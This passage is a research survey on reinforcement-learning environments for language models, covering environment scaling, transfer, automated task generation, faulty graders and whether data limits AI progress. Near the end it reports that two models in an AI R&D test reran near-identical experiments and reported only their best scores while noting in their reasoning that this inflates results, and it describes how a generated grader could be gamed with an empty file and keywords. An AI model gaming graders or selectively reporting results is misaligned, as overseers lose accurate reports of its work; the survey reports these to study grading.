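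Other projects report diminishing returns. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports a smaller gain from 75 to 85 environments than from 50 to 75, but the second step added fewer environments, so this is weak evidence. Jiaxin Zhang (2026), in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, cites stronger cases. In one, Agent-World, the average score roughly doubled over the first few hundred environments and then levelled off. The formula from He and colleagues predicts something similar, since each doubling of the number of environments takes twice as many new ones as the last.

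### Gains on the builders' tests and on other people's

Zeng and colleagues' 50 unseen problem types were new to the model but resembled its training set, since the same people wrote them in the same form. For a more demanding test, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all 400 programs and measured it on six benchmarks that others had made. The model had already stopped improving on a large collection of ordinary problems. It gained 3.4 points, compared with 0.5 points from continuing its original training with three times the computing power. The training did transfer, but the gain was modest for 400 hand-written programs.

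Gains on automatically generated tasks sometimes fail to carry over to tasks that people built. Jiaxin Zhang describes Endless Terminals, a system that generates command-line tasks automatically. Models trained on these tasks improved strongly on held-out tasks from the same generator. On TerminalBench 2.0, a human-built benchmark, their scores stayed low unless they had first imitated examples of tool use.

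The model Guru-7B averaged 43.3% over 17 benchmarks, while the best rival model averaged 35.4%. But 15 of those benchmarks fall within the six domains Guru-7B was trained on. On the other two, which test instruction following and a mixture of new questions, it averaged 27.2%, behind General Reasoner's 29.7%. The 32-billion-parameter version of Guru led its rivals on both, so the larger model may have learned something more general.

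### The "GPT-3 moment" argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, accept that transfer is poor but attribute this to the small number of training environments. Before GPT-3, developers had to fine-tune a language model separately for each task. GPT-3 had trained on so much varied text that it could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The three, whose company Mechanize sells environments, expect models trained with reinforcement learning in thousands of diverse environments to adapt to new tasks in a similar way.

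They estimate the amount of practice in "task-time", the time that people would need to do the same tasks once.

1. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, that is 3 million minutes, or about six years without a break.
2. Its reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A budget as large as the pretraining of a leading model would be about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times more.
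3. If developers keep the same number of attempts per task and passes over the data, task-time also grows a thousandfold, to about 6,000 years.

They treat 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude and compare it with the human work that went into Windows Server 2008 or the game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

The starting figure is probably too high. The R1-Zero run described earlier made 512 attempts per step, 16 per question, so it used 32 questions a step. Over 10,400 steps, that is at most 333,000 different questions, or about three years of task-time.

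The scaling step is even less certain. Making 64 attempts per task instead of 16 would cut the 6,000 years to 1,500. A model with ten times as many active parameters needs about ten times as much computation per token, so the same budget would cover about 600 years. Fewer passes over each task would raise the figure. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the number of attempts and passes could change in either direction.

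Six thousand years is about 50 million hours. That is 600 million five-minute tasks, which would cost $120 billion even at $200 each. If each task took a person eight hours, about six million would be enough, at a cost of roughly $1 billion to $13 billion at the usual prices. Barnett and colleagues hope to avoid much of this work through "replication training", in which a model has to reproduce an existing program and the grader compares how the two programs behave. People have already written the software to be reproduced, as they had already written the text used to train GPT-3.

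But the estimate of 6,000 years measures how much practice a developer could use up with a certain amount of computing power, not whether that practice would produce broad transfer. The case for transfer rests on the analogy with text, and two differences weaken that analogy. Web text covers law, cookery, grief and football because people wrote about them for their own reasons, whereas replication training covers only software. Text also provides far more feedback per token, as explained earlier.

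The experiments since then support a milder version of the argument. Variety in training environments improves performance on unfamiliar tasks, as Barnett and colleagues expected. If He and colleagues' exponent of 0.41 held over a thousandfold increase in environments, that increase would remove about 94% of the removable loss. However, their measurements covered only a 32-fold range. A curve of this kind also implies gradual improvement without a sudden jump in broad ability, though a model could still cross a threshold of usefulness along the way.

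### Dwarkesh Patel's objection

Dwarkesh Patel, a technology podcast host (not the Patel who reported on environment prices), argued in December 2025 that developers buying so many environments is a bad sign. These environments teach models tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People do not have to practice using every program they might need, because they can learn on the job. Patel reasons that if models will soon learn the same way, building in skills beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, they are still far from human-level ability.

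One reply is that training a skill into a model can make sense even if the model could learn it on the job, because a developer can train a model once and run millions of copies, while a company has to train each new employee. Patel accepts this argument for common tools such as browsers. He thinks it fails for most jobs because they depend on knowledge specific to one company or team, and nobody will build an environment for each small part of that work.

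The experiments give him some support. Xi and colleagues' model became much worse at online shopping after training on grid puzzles, which would not happen to a person who spent a week on them. But the experiments also show that developers are doing more than installing skills one at a time. Training on 256 kinds of problem helped with 50 others, and practice on eight software projects helped with projects the model had never seen.

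Training could also have a result between the two Patel considers, human-like learning and failure. With enough environments, most common kinds of work might be close to something the model has practised, even if it never learns as a person does. Such a model could be very useful while still depending on people to supply new environments as work changes. Barnett and colleagues seem to expect something like this from replication training. They doubt it would give models the open-ended abilities people have, and describe it as a bridge to some later method.

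## Can software and language models build the environments?

A language model can now write a task, including its tools, data and grader, for less than ten cents, while people charge $200 to $2,000 for one. If the cheap tasks were as good, developers could afford the thousands of different environments that broad transfer seems to require. Software can already do much of the construction, but most methods start from something people built, and confirming that a grader is right is much harder than writing one.

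### Databases and tools written as code

A lot of office work consists of looking up records and changing them, so a small database and a set of functions can stand in for a workplace. Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) is an open collection of such environments, including a day spa, all written by a language model.

1. The model chooses a domain and defines its records. The spa has services, therapists and appointments.
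2. It writes the tools as short Python functions. One lists the services, and another books an appointment after checking that the therapist is free and has the right specialty.
3. It fills the database and writes a request. Sarah wants a Swedish massage with any available therapist who does massage.
4. It writes a grader that inspects the database after an attempt. This one looks for an appointment in Sarah's name for that service.
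5. It writes a reference solution, which is a list of tool calls that should complete the task.
6. A program runs the grader twice. The grader must fail the untouched database and pass the database that the reference solution produces.

Step 6 catches graders that pass everything or nothing, but it misses subtler faults. The spa grader returns a pass as soon as it finds the massage, so a model that also booked Sarah a facial and a manicure would still pass.

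*EnvScaler* (2026) explains why builders write such environments as code. If a language model makes up each tool's response instead, the responses may contradict one another, because nothing keeps a reliable record of what has changed. But many earlier coded environments either offered isolated functions with no lasting state or needed an existing set of tools or recorded attempts to start from.

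*Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) describes AgentScaler, which also builds tools as code on top of databases. Its developers collected successful examples from the environments and trained models on those examples in two stages, first for general tool use and then for particular domains. The resulting models outperformed other open models with under a trillion parameters on three tool-use benchmarks. The developers left reinforcement learning for later, so this result supports using generated environments as a source of examples to imitate. That use is less demanding because a model that imitates examples cannot exploit a faulty grader.

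### Pairing a task writer with a solver

Language models often fail to produce a good hard task in one attempt. Prime Intellect follows a method from DeepSeek-V3.2, in which a model starts with a trivial task and makes it harder in stages. Prime Intellect uses GLM-5.1 for this, which can add records, constraints, irrelevant tools or spelling mistakes. At each of five levels, GPT-5-mini attempts the task 20 times, and a program accepts the task only if the success rate falls within a set range, from 80–100% at the first level to 0–20% at the last. More than 1,000 copies of GLM-5.1 ran in parallel for several days with almost no supervision and produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 domains.

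The success rate shows that a task is hard for the solver, but not why. In the hardest version of the spa task, a pregnant customer asks for a soft massage. Most of GLM-5.1's failed attempts book the "Prenatal Massage", which the database lists as medium pressure. The grader requires the "Couples Massage", because its pressure is light. Prime Intellect describes the failure as a model relying on general knowledge instead of checking the data. That is a real weakness, but a human receptionist might well book the prenatal massage too, or at least ask the customer. The problem is plainer in an easier version, where Prime Intellect's description gives the budget as $195 but the customer's request gives it as $200. If the grader uses the lower figure, it rejects a $198 booking that the customer would accept.

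The first training results are encouraging but limited. During 200 steps of reinforcement learning, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its average reward on the generated tasks from 30% to about 70%. In a separate experiment, Prime Intellect trained a base model to imitate 4,417 of GLM-5.1's attempts. The trained model's score on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, rose from 18.9% to 52.3%, and its score on a subset of the harder MCP-Atlas rose from 0.6% to 12.1%. Other developers made these tests, so some of what the model learned carried over beyond the generated tasks. But the training examples came from GLM-5.1, a much stronger model, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the environments from the effect of copying that model.

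### Turning existing software into tasks

Software projects already contain most of what a task needs, including a working program and tests that check it. *SWE-smith* (2025) turns these into tasks by adding bugs to the program. It can have a language model rewrite a function badly, alter the code by fixed rules, undo a past change or combine several bugs. It then runs the project's tests and keeps the bugs that make some of them fail. The tests are used to grade attempted fixes, and the original code is a known solution.

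The method produced more than 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, or about 390 per project. It needs little setup because one installation of a project can serve hundreds of bugs. However, bugs inserted deliberately may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) addresses this by reversing real bug fixes to get examples of correct code becoming faulty, then training a model on them to insert similar bugs elsewhere. In comparisons of how likely bugs were to occur in real development, bugs from two versions of this second method won 55.9% and 61.2% of the time, a modest advantage.

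*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) instead automates the installation of many more projects. Its tasks come from 5,200 real projects, compared with 3,500 in the next largest collection of real projects. This may be the better approach, since He and colleagues found that a model learned more from eight versions each of eight projects than from 64 versions of one.

In replication training, the proposal from Barnett and colleagues described above, a model copies a whole program. The grader runs the original and the copy on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Barnett and colleagues suggest using simple command-line tools for obscure hashing and encryption algorithms. A hashing program turns any input into a short code that changes completely if the input changes slightly, so matching outputs are strong evidence that the copy is right. But a copy with one small mistake usually gets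 every output wrong, so the grader gives it no partial credit.

Most other software has the reverse problem, because a faulty copy can behave correctly almost all the time. If a mistake affects one input in 1,000, a grader that tries 500 random inputs will miss it 61% of the time. The developer also has to make sure the model isn't reproducing the original code from its pretraining text, which may be one reason to prefer obscure programs.

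### ClawEnvKit's 1,040 environments for $80

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process of building environments for assistants like OpenClaw, which let a language model work with a person's email, calendar and files. Each environment is a single task with its own tools, data and grader. A user types a request for, say, ten email tasks of medium difficulty, and three components produce them.

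1. The parser makes one call to a language model, which identifies the services needed and breaks the request into parts that a program can check. These are actions (create an event), objects (the meeting) and constraints (delete nothing).
2. The generator has a language model write the task, choose the tools, invent the data and draw up a scoring plan. The plan combines checks of 15 kinds, such as whether the assistant used a certain tool, whether its answer contains certain words and how highly a judging model rates the answer. If a service is missing, the generator builds a simulated one and asks the user to confirm it.
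3. The validator runs 12 structural checks. For example, the scoring weights must add up to one, every tool must exist, and no safety rule may forbid an action that the scoring requires. It then confirms that the environment covers every part the parser identified. Finally, one call to a language model asks whether the task is solvable. If an environment fails, the generator tries again, up to three times.

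The team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 1,040 environments in 18 hours for $80, or about eight cents each. They estimate that writing one task by hand takes two hours, so people would need 2,080 hours to write the same number.

The checks show that an environment runs and that its scoring plan at least mentions everything in the request. The grader reads the simulated services' logs, so the log checks give an assistant no credit for emails it says it sent but didn't. But unlike General Agent, the validator doesn't run a reference solution, so the evidence that a task is solvable is one model's opinion.

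One of the team's own examples shows the flaws a task can still have. The assistant has to recover a corrupted database. The only file supplied is a text file with instructions and details of the database, so unless those instructions also create the database, there is nothing to recover. The scoring plan gives 35% for an answer that contains "WAL", "journal" and "recovery", 10% for "checkpoint" and "integrity", and 5% if a file called recovered.db exists. The judging model decides the other 50%. An assistant could therefore earn half the marks for completion by creating an empty file with that name and writing a sentence that contains those five words.

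The final score makes this worse. It is

R = safety × (0.8 · completion + 0.2 · robustness)

where safety is 0 if the assistant breaks a safety rule and 1 otherwise, and robustness is the share of deliberately caused tool errors from which it recovers. Robustness defaults to 1 if no errors occur. Even if the judge gave nothing, the fake recovery would score 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.588 across the whole collection.

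To check for grading errors, the team inspected 52 attempts that scored below 0.4 even though the assistant had made at least ten tool calls. They found no valid solution that the grader had marked down. In 43 of the attempts, the assistant had used a wrong parameter name. This is evidence that the graders are not too strict, but the check could not reveal graders that are too generous, because it covered only low scores.

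Their comparison with hand-written tasks has a similar limit. A judging model rated the generated tasks slightly higher for clarity (3.5 against 3.4 out of 5) and for how well the scoring matched the task (0.59 against 0.51 out of 1). But the judge could not see the scoring code of the hand-written tasks, and the team accepts that this explains the second gap. The team used the environments only to test models, so it is unknown how well a model would learn from them.

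### Environment counts in model reports

Developers of leading open models already train on large numbers of generated environments. DeepSeek reported more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for V3.2. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported more than 200,000 environments for its M2.5 model, according to Li, Li and colleagues.

The hundredfold gap between these counts probably comes more from different definitions of an environment than from differences in training. If every software task with its own copy of a project counts as an environment, the 24,667 coding tasks used for V3.2 could add almost that many to DeepSeek's total. A high count also doesn't guarantee a strong model. M2.5 scored lowest of the eight models tested on ClawEnvKit's full collection, with 43.6%, though it came fifth on a 104-task version, with 51.4%. A developer has to train the same model with and without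 generated environments to find out how much they contribute.

### Environments that adapt to the learner

A fixed collection of tasks becomes less useful as the model learning from it improves. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) rewrites tasks during training. When the learner succeeds in more than 80% of its attempts at a task, a second language model makes the task harder, using a summary of the learner's mistakes. When the learner succeeds in fewer than 20%, the second model makes the task easier, for instance by adding a hint. The system keeps a harder version only if it lowers the success rate but leaves it above 20%, and an easier version only if it raises the rate but leaves it below 80%. In a simulated household, for example, the learner always succeeded but spent most of its steps searching, so the rewritten task asked for an object that appears less often.

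The paper's largest gains come from combining several changes, including training a reward model to score individual steps. Adding task rewriting to the other changes raised success from 55.6% to 60.2% on household tasks and from 49.6% to 52.1% on computer tasks. On unfamiliar kinds of task, it added 1.8 and 1.3 points. These gains are useful but make up a small part of the total improvement.

Changing the goal of a computer task also requires a new grader, so Wang and colleagues prepared altered versions of 47 of their 230 training tasks, with graders, before training began. They report that the trained reward model alone gave better results than the human-written graders. But the reward model had learned partly from those graders' verdicts, so it still depended on earlier human work.

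Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, avoid writing new graders by placing a layer of software around an existing environment. Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on a desk. The layer can hide the mug in a drawer, so that the model has to search for it, or cut the room description to two sentences. It can also join the task to a second one. The original grader still checks whether the mug is on the desk. A language model watches the learner's attempts, identifies a weakness, writes a change that targets it and tests the change on new attempts. (The team tested joined tasks separately, because the automatic process could not easily observe both halves.)

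The best-known result, a gain of 9.0 points on unfamiliar household tasks, came from giving a model written advice without changing its weights. The model's success rate was 70.4% with advice drawn from attempts in the altered environments, compared with 61.4% with advice from the original environments. When the team used reinforcement learning instead, success on familiar kinds of household task rose from 81.4% to 87.9%, while success on unfamiliar kinds fell from 89.6% to 88.8%. Targeted practice clearly helped with familiar kinds of task, but this experiment gives no sign that it broadened what the model could do.

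In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) let a four-billion-parameter Qwen model adjust its own training puzzles. The model must guide several agents across a grid without letting them collide or fall into holes. After each round of training, it reads a summary of its failures and sets three numbers for each of eight grid sizes: the share of puzzles, the density of holes and how often an agent must wait. A program written by people then generates 4,000 puzzles with those settings.

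| Who chose the settings | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, fixed | 40.4% | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| Untrained base model | 45.2% | 27.6% | 16.0% |
| The model being trained | 51.7% | 33.1% | 18.7% |

The figures are the share of valid solutions. All training puzzles had two agents, so the gains carried over to grids with more agents. The untrained designer initially dropped the larger grids, while the trained one focused on grids just within its ability. Chen and colleagues suggest that practice makes a model better at identifying its own weaknesses.

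However, the gain depends heavily on the designer's instructions. When they included full details of the training algorithm, the three-agent result was 38.8%, worse than with random settings. The team also compared six sets of instructions on the same puzzles used for the final results, which probably overstates how well the best set works. Choosing 24 numbers is also only a small part of designing an environment.

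### What people still supply

| Method | What software does | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Databases and tools (*EnvScaler*, AgentScaler, General Agent) | Writes schemas, tools, data and tasks | The pipeline and its acceptance rules; in General Agent, also the task format and nine ways to add difficulty |
| *SWE-smith* and its successors | Inserts bugs or installs projects | Working projects, their tests and past fixes |
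| Replication training | Compares two programs' outputs | The original programs |
| ClawEnvKit | Writes tasks, data and scoring plans | 15 simulated services and 104 scenarios from a hand-built benchmark; the kinds of check |
| *RLAnything* | Rewrites tasks | Starting tasks and most graders for computer use |
| *EnvHarness* | Changes starting states and rules | Complete environments with graders |
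| *From Trainee to Trainer* | Chooses 24 settings | The puzzle generator, the rules and the scoring |

The models that generate the environments also learned from human text. GLM-5.1 can generate a plausible spa because people have written a lot about spas. For subjects that hardly appear in its training text, such as one insurance company's internal procedures, the details would be guesses, and checks for internal consistency would not catch the wrong ones.

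### Faulty graders

Filtering for hard tasks can increase the share of faulty ones. Suppose 5% of a writer's drafts have graders that usually reject correct work, and 10% of the sound drafts are very hard. If a developer keeps only drafts that the solver rarely passes, 5 faulty drafts and 9.5 sound ones remain from every 100, so about a third of the kept tasks are faulty. A task that the solver never passes is even more likely to be faulty.

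A stronger solver can help separate hard tasks from broken ones. Wang and colleagues had a stronger solver try each accepted task 16 times, and it succeeded at least once on 94% to 97% of them. *Environment Duels* (2026), in which language models write environments for one another, runs two audits on cases that no model solves and discards those found invalid in both. Neither method detects a grader that accepts bad work, because a task with such a grader looks solvable.

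Finding those usually means reading successful attempts or doing a trial training run, and either costs far more than writing the task. Li, Li and colleagues estimate that one attempt at all 1,040 of their tasks costs $20 to $50 with a cheap model. Making 64 attempts at each would cost $1.20 to $3.10 per task, or 16 to 40 times the price of generating it. Reviewing each task for ten minutes would take a person 173 hours. The eight-cent price therefore covers only a draft of the task. Thorough checking could still cost much less than building the task by hand, but it would take up most of the budget.

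### Narrow variety

Generated collections can contain thousands of tasks and still cover a narrow range of work. ClawEnvKit's 1,040 environments are ten variations on each of 104 scenarios. Most share the same few services, so by Zhang and colleagues' definition they are mainly new tasks under existing rules. General Agent is more varied, since 78% of its 8,159 tools appear in only one domain. But in every domain, one request leads to a series of database calls and a check of the final state. The request never changes partway through, and no other worker edits the records.

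Simulated services are also more predictable than real ones, which may require a login, limit how often a program can call them or change their data format. A model may learn to depend on that predictability, which could help explain the poor transfer from Endless Terminals described earlier.

Huang and colleagues compared the two directly by extracting written advice from 300 human-built environments and 300 generated by SWE-smith, then giving each set of advice to a model. The model solved 47.7% of bugs on SWE-bench Verified without advice, 52.1% with advice from the human-built environments, and 50.4% with advice from the generated ones. The 1.7-point gap between the two sets is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so generated tasks may be nearly as good for this purpose, at least when people wrote the underlying projects.

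Developers have few ways to measure variety before training. Li and colleagues find in their survey that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that methods for measuring diversity, complexity and realism need much more research.

### Tasks beyond the generator's ability

GLM-5.1 wrote the General Agent tasks, and it succeeds in 79% of attempts even at the hardest level. On half of those tasks, it succeeds at least 98% of the time, so most groups of eight attempts on them would give it no training signal. The collection can train weaker models but would do little to improve GLM-5.1. Prime Intellect plans to extend the hardest tasks and test them on a stronger solver.

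A model can sometimes write a task that it would struggle to solve, because the writer knows where the answer is. GLM-5.1 solves the hardest version of the spa task in 22% of attempts, although some of that difficulty comes from the questionable grader. Breaking a program is also easier than repairing it. In *Environment Duels*, the writer tries to build an environment that capable models fail without a certain hint and pass with it. That result is evidence that the task is hard but possible.

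Real software can set a higher limit. A project's history contains fixes that took skilled programmers days to find, and replication training could require programs that no current model could design alone. In both cases, people have done the difficult work, and the grader compares the model's result with theirs. For a problem that nobody has solved, the grader has to recognize a correct answer without a reference solution. A proof checker can do this in mathematics. For a business strategy or a medical treatment, the developer would need either a trustworthy judge or a real-world trial.

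## How far have text and environments limited progress so far?

Language models have kept improving quickly despite any shortage of text or environments. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3%.

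If either input is a bottleneck, then, it must limit how fast models improve or which kinds of work they improve at.

### Would better environments cause a sudden jump?

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks better environments had already produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so developers need further improvements just to keep up the same pace. He was disagreeing with people who argued in 2025 that developers had so far used poor environments and that models would leap ahead once good ones arrived.

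People working on an advance often think it is large enough to break the trend, but the trend is the sum of such advances. Greenblatt counts perhaps two in about 20 years that did break it: training neural networks at large scale, starting with the image classifier AlexNet, and large-scale pretraining, starting with GPT-1. He accepts that environments matter, and his argument implies that progress would slow if they stopped improving.

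Developers may have started late, so most of the benefit may be still to come. In a comment on the essay, Vladimir Nesov similarly expects developers to do reinforcement learning well only in 2026 or 2027, because Anthropic took about a year and a half to match OpenAI's early chatbots and Google took longer. Greenblatt answers this kind of objection by arguing that the people and money for environments would come from other work that was nearly as useful. If engineers produce 10% more progress on environments than on their previous projects, moving them adds only that 10%.

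Models could also build environments for their successors, which would then build better ones. Greenblatt accepts that this loop could speed up progress but expects it to start gradually, because models can help people build mediocre environments long before they can build good ones alone. He guessed that to build good ones alone, models would need to complete 24-hour tasks 80% of the time, perhaps around 2028. The automated methods described in the previous section are consistent with this view, since models can draft tasks for cents but thorough checking still costs much more.

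Progress has since outpaced the earlier trend, at least at Anthropic. Staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using a measure that combines benchmarks of well-specified tasks, they estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure was 1.4 when all developers' models were included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

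METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. At 1.9 times the old rate, each year brings an extra 0.9 years' worth of progress, so about 0.2 years would come from everything else, including extra computing power and human-built environments. This supports Greenblatt's doubts about a jump from human-built environments. But AI assistance may include building environments, the loop he expected to be slow. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the assistance went into that, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

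### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that much of the second part is really better data, and he counts environments as data. His main example compares two openly available models. Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, and he attributes this almost entirely to its training data. (Epoch AI also calls the usual term a misnomer in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, because it covers data as well.)

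Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better chosen, so the example cannot separate quality from quantity. Millidge suggested a cleaner test, which is to train old and new designs on old and new data with the same computing power. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a small version of this. The team took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. They then calculated a compute multiplier,

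M = (computing power the 2019 version needs) / (computing power the newer version needs)

for the same average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With the largest budget, M was 12.0 for the newer text and 3.7 for the newer recipe.

If the two gains were independent, together they would multiply efficiency by about 44. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so they overlap considerably. Text contributes more whichever change comes first. Adding the new recipe to the new text multiplies efficiency by 15/12, or 1.25, while adding the new text to the new recipe multiplies it by about four.

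These models were tiny, trained with about a millionth of the computation used to pretrain a leading model. Larger models have more spare capacity and may be harmed less by poor text. The measure also captures little of the benefit of changes that make large training runs possible, such as those that keep the weights stable. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in English, which favours some collections of text over others.

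The gain from better text came mainly from better filters rather than more human writing, since most of the collections are selections from the same set of web pages, Common Crawl. Better filters reduce the computing power a developer needs, but they can only select from the pages that exist. Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could test filters by trial and error. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, so Millidge's claim about environments remains untested.

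### How capability grows with reinforcement learning compute

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two ways to use more computing power: running more reinforcement learning, and letting the finished model write longer reasoning before it answers, called inference scaling. Ord read the effect of each from charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model.

On the AIME mathematics competition, using 100 times as much computing power for inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 points per tenfold increase. OpenAI's next model, o3, followed roughly the same trend. Because accuracy rises about half as fast with reinforcement learning, using k times as much computing power for it improves accuracy only about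 as much as using √k times as much for inference, so a 10,000-fold increase for reinforcement learning matches a 100-fold increase for inference.

Developers at first used so little reinforcement learning that they could greatly increase it without adding much to the total computing power used for training. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by about 9%. If it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In November 2025, Ord thought leading developers were close to using as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. He expected perhaps another jump or two, after which most gains from this kind of training would require longer reasoning that uses more computing power. He also estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a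 millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

The millionfold figure is much less certain than the slope. It combines the slope with older estimates of how inference compares with pretraining, one of which comes from board games. The slope comes from one company's charts, and the training curves cover one kind of mathematics test.

The shallow slope also has two possible explanations that would make it less of a fixed limit. One is that answers tend to grow longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times as much computing power allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope by itself.

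The other is a shortage of environments. In the experiments by He and colleagues described earlier, the exponents were 0.41 for environments and 0.11 for attempts per task. On those curves, halving the removable loss takes about 5.4 times as many environments or about 550 times as many attempts per task, though the second figure goes far beyond the range they tested. If developers kept making more attempts at the same tasks, they would therefore see poor returns, and Ord's slope would partly reflect a lack of new environments. OpenAI has not published the mix of tasks behind its curves, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

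METR's estimate shows that progress has not slowed since Ord wrote, but this is only indirect evidence about the slope, because the gains may have come from pretraining, better environments or longer reasoning. Some evidence fits his expectation that inference would become a large cost. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But Anthropic charges less per token for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor, though the price per token does not show how many tokens a task takes.

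### Does ability follow cheap and exact grading?

If graders are a bottleneck, models should be strongest where a program can grade work cheaply and exactly. Mathematics fits this well because a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. Anthropic reports that its new model wrote a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A person can miss such an error in a prose proof, but a checker would reject it in a complete formal proof.

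In coding, tests can establish that a program works, but project maintainers also care about its design. Cognition's benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades whether maintainers would accept a change into their project. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, finds that models struggle with what users want but do not say, and with the long-term effects of a change.

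Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon had similar scores on the previous version of the benchmark. On the new version, which has higher standards and larger tasks, Opus 5.5 scored about nine points lower, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. The easier test had not revealed this large difference in ability.

Office work is even harder to grade exactly, and models remain less dependable at it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which also involves work that is hard to grade, rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, so a lack of exact graders does not prevent rapid improvement. Training on tasks that are easy to grade may carry over to this work, or models may now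 judge it well enough for developers to train on it directly.

OpenAI's research agents do not fit the expectation that agents succeed more often at work that is easier to grade, either. For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rates were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Serving code should be easier to grade, since a program can test whether it works and how fast it runs. The serving tasks may be harder, or the standard for success at monitoring may be lower.

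A grade can also be exact but take too much computing time to repeat. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. The test compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for training time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

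Both models also repeated nearly identical runs and reported the best scores, although they wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate their results. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average.

Models did better on a research task that takes less compute to grade. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. The scoring runs each solution 200 times, which averages out most of the luck. Fable found new ideas, while the earlier Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings, such as the length of training. Speeding up one small program is also a much narrower problem than inventing a general training method, so the compute needed for grading may explain only part of the difference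 in results.

Poor grading also makes progress harder to measure. Benchmarks need graders just as training does, so the best evidence of progress comes from the tasks where training is easiest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Other explanations for the unevenness

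Mathematics and coding have exact graders, but they also have several other advantages. Each of those could produce a similar pattern.

| Explanation | Why it would favour mathematics and code | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Text coverage | People have published a great deal about both | Train with equally good graders on well-documented and obscure subjects |
| Visual perception | Both consist mostly of text, while many freelance projects involve drawings or video | Give models the same project as images and as an exact written description |
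| Task length | Many problems are shorter than a complete freelance project | Compare fields using tasks that take people the same time |
| Commercial demand | Customers pay well for coding, so developers concentrate on it | Compare exactly graded tasks that have large and small markets |
| Compute | Developers may use more of it to train and run models on these subjects | Keep the environments fixed and vary the computing power |

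OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If doubling a task's length were like adding a second task with the same, independent chance of failure, they would have completed only 21% (0.46²) of the longer tasks. Task length matters less than that estimate implies, but researchers choose which tasks to delegate and may hand over only the long ones that look manageable.

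Gaps in the training text cannot fully explain the results of Owen and Bye's test. They also tried newer models whose training data probably included the paper on the human method. GPT-6 Astra based its solution on what it remembered of the method and still did not match the paper's score, so carrying out the idea was difficult even with the right text.

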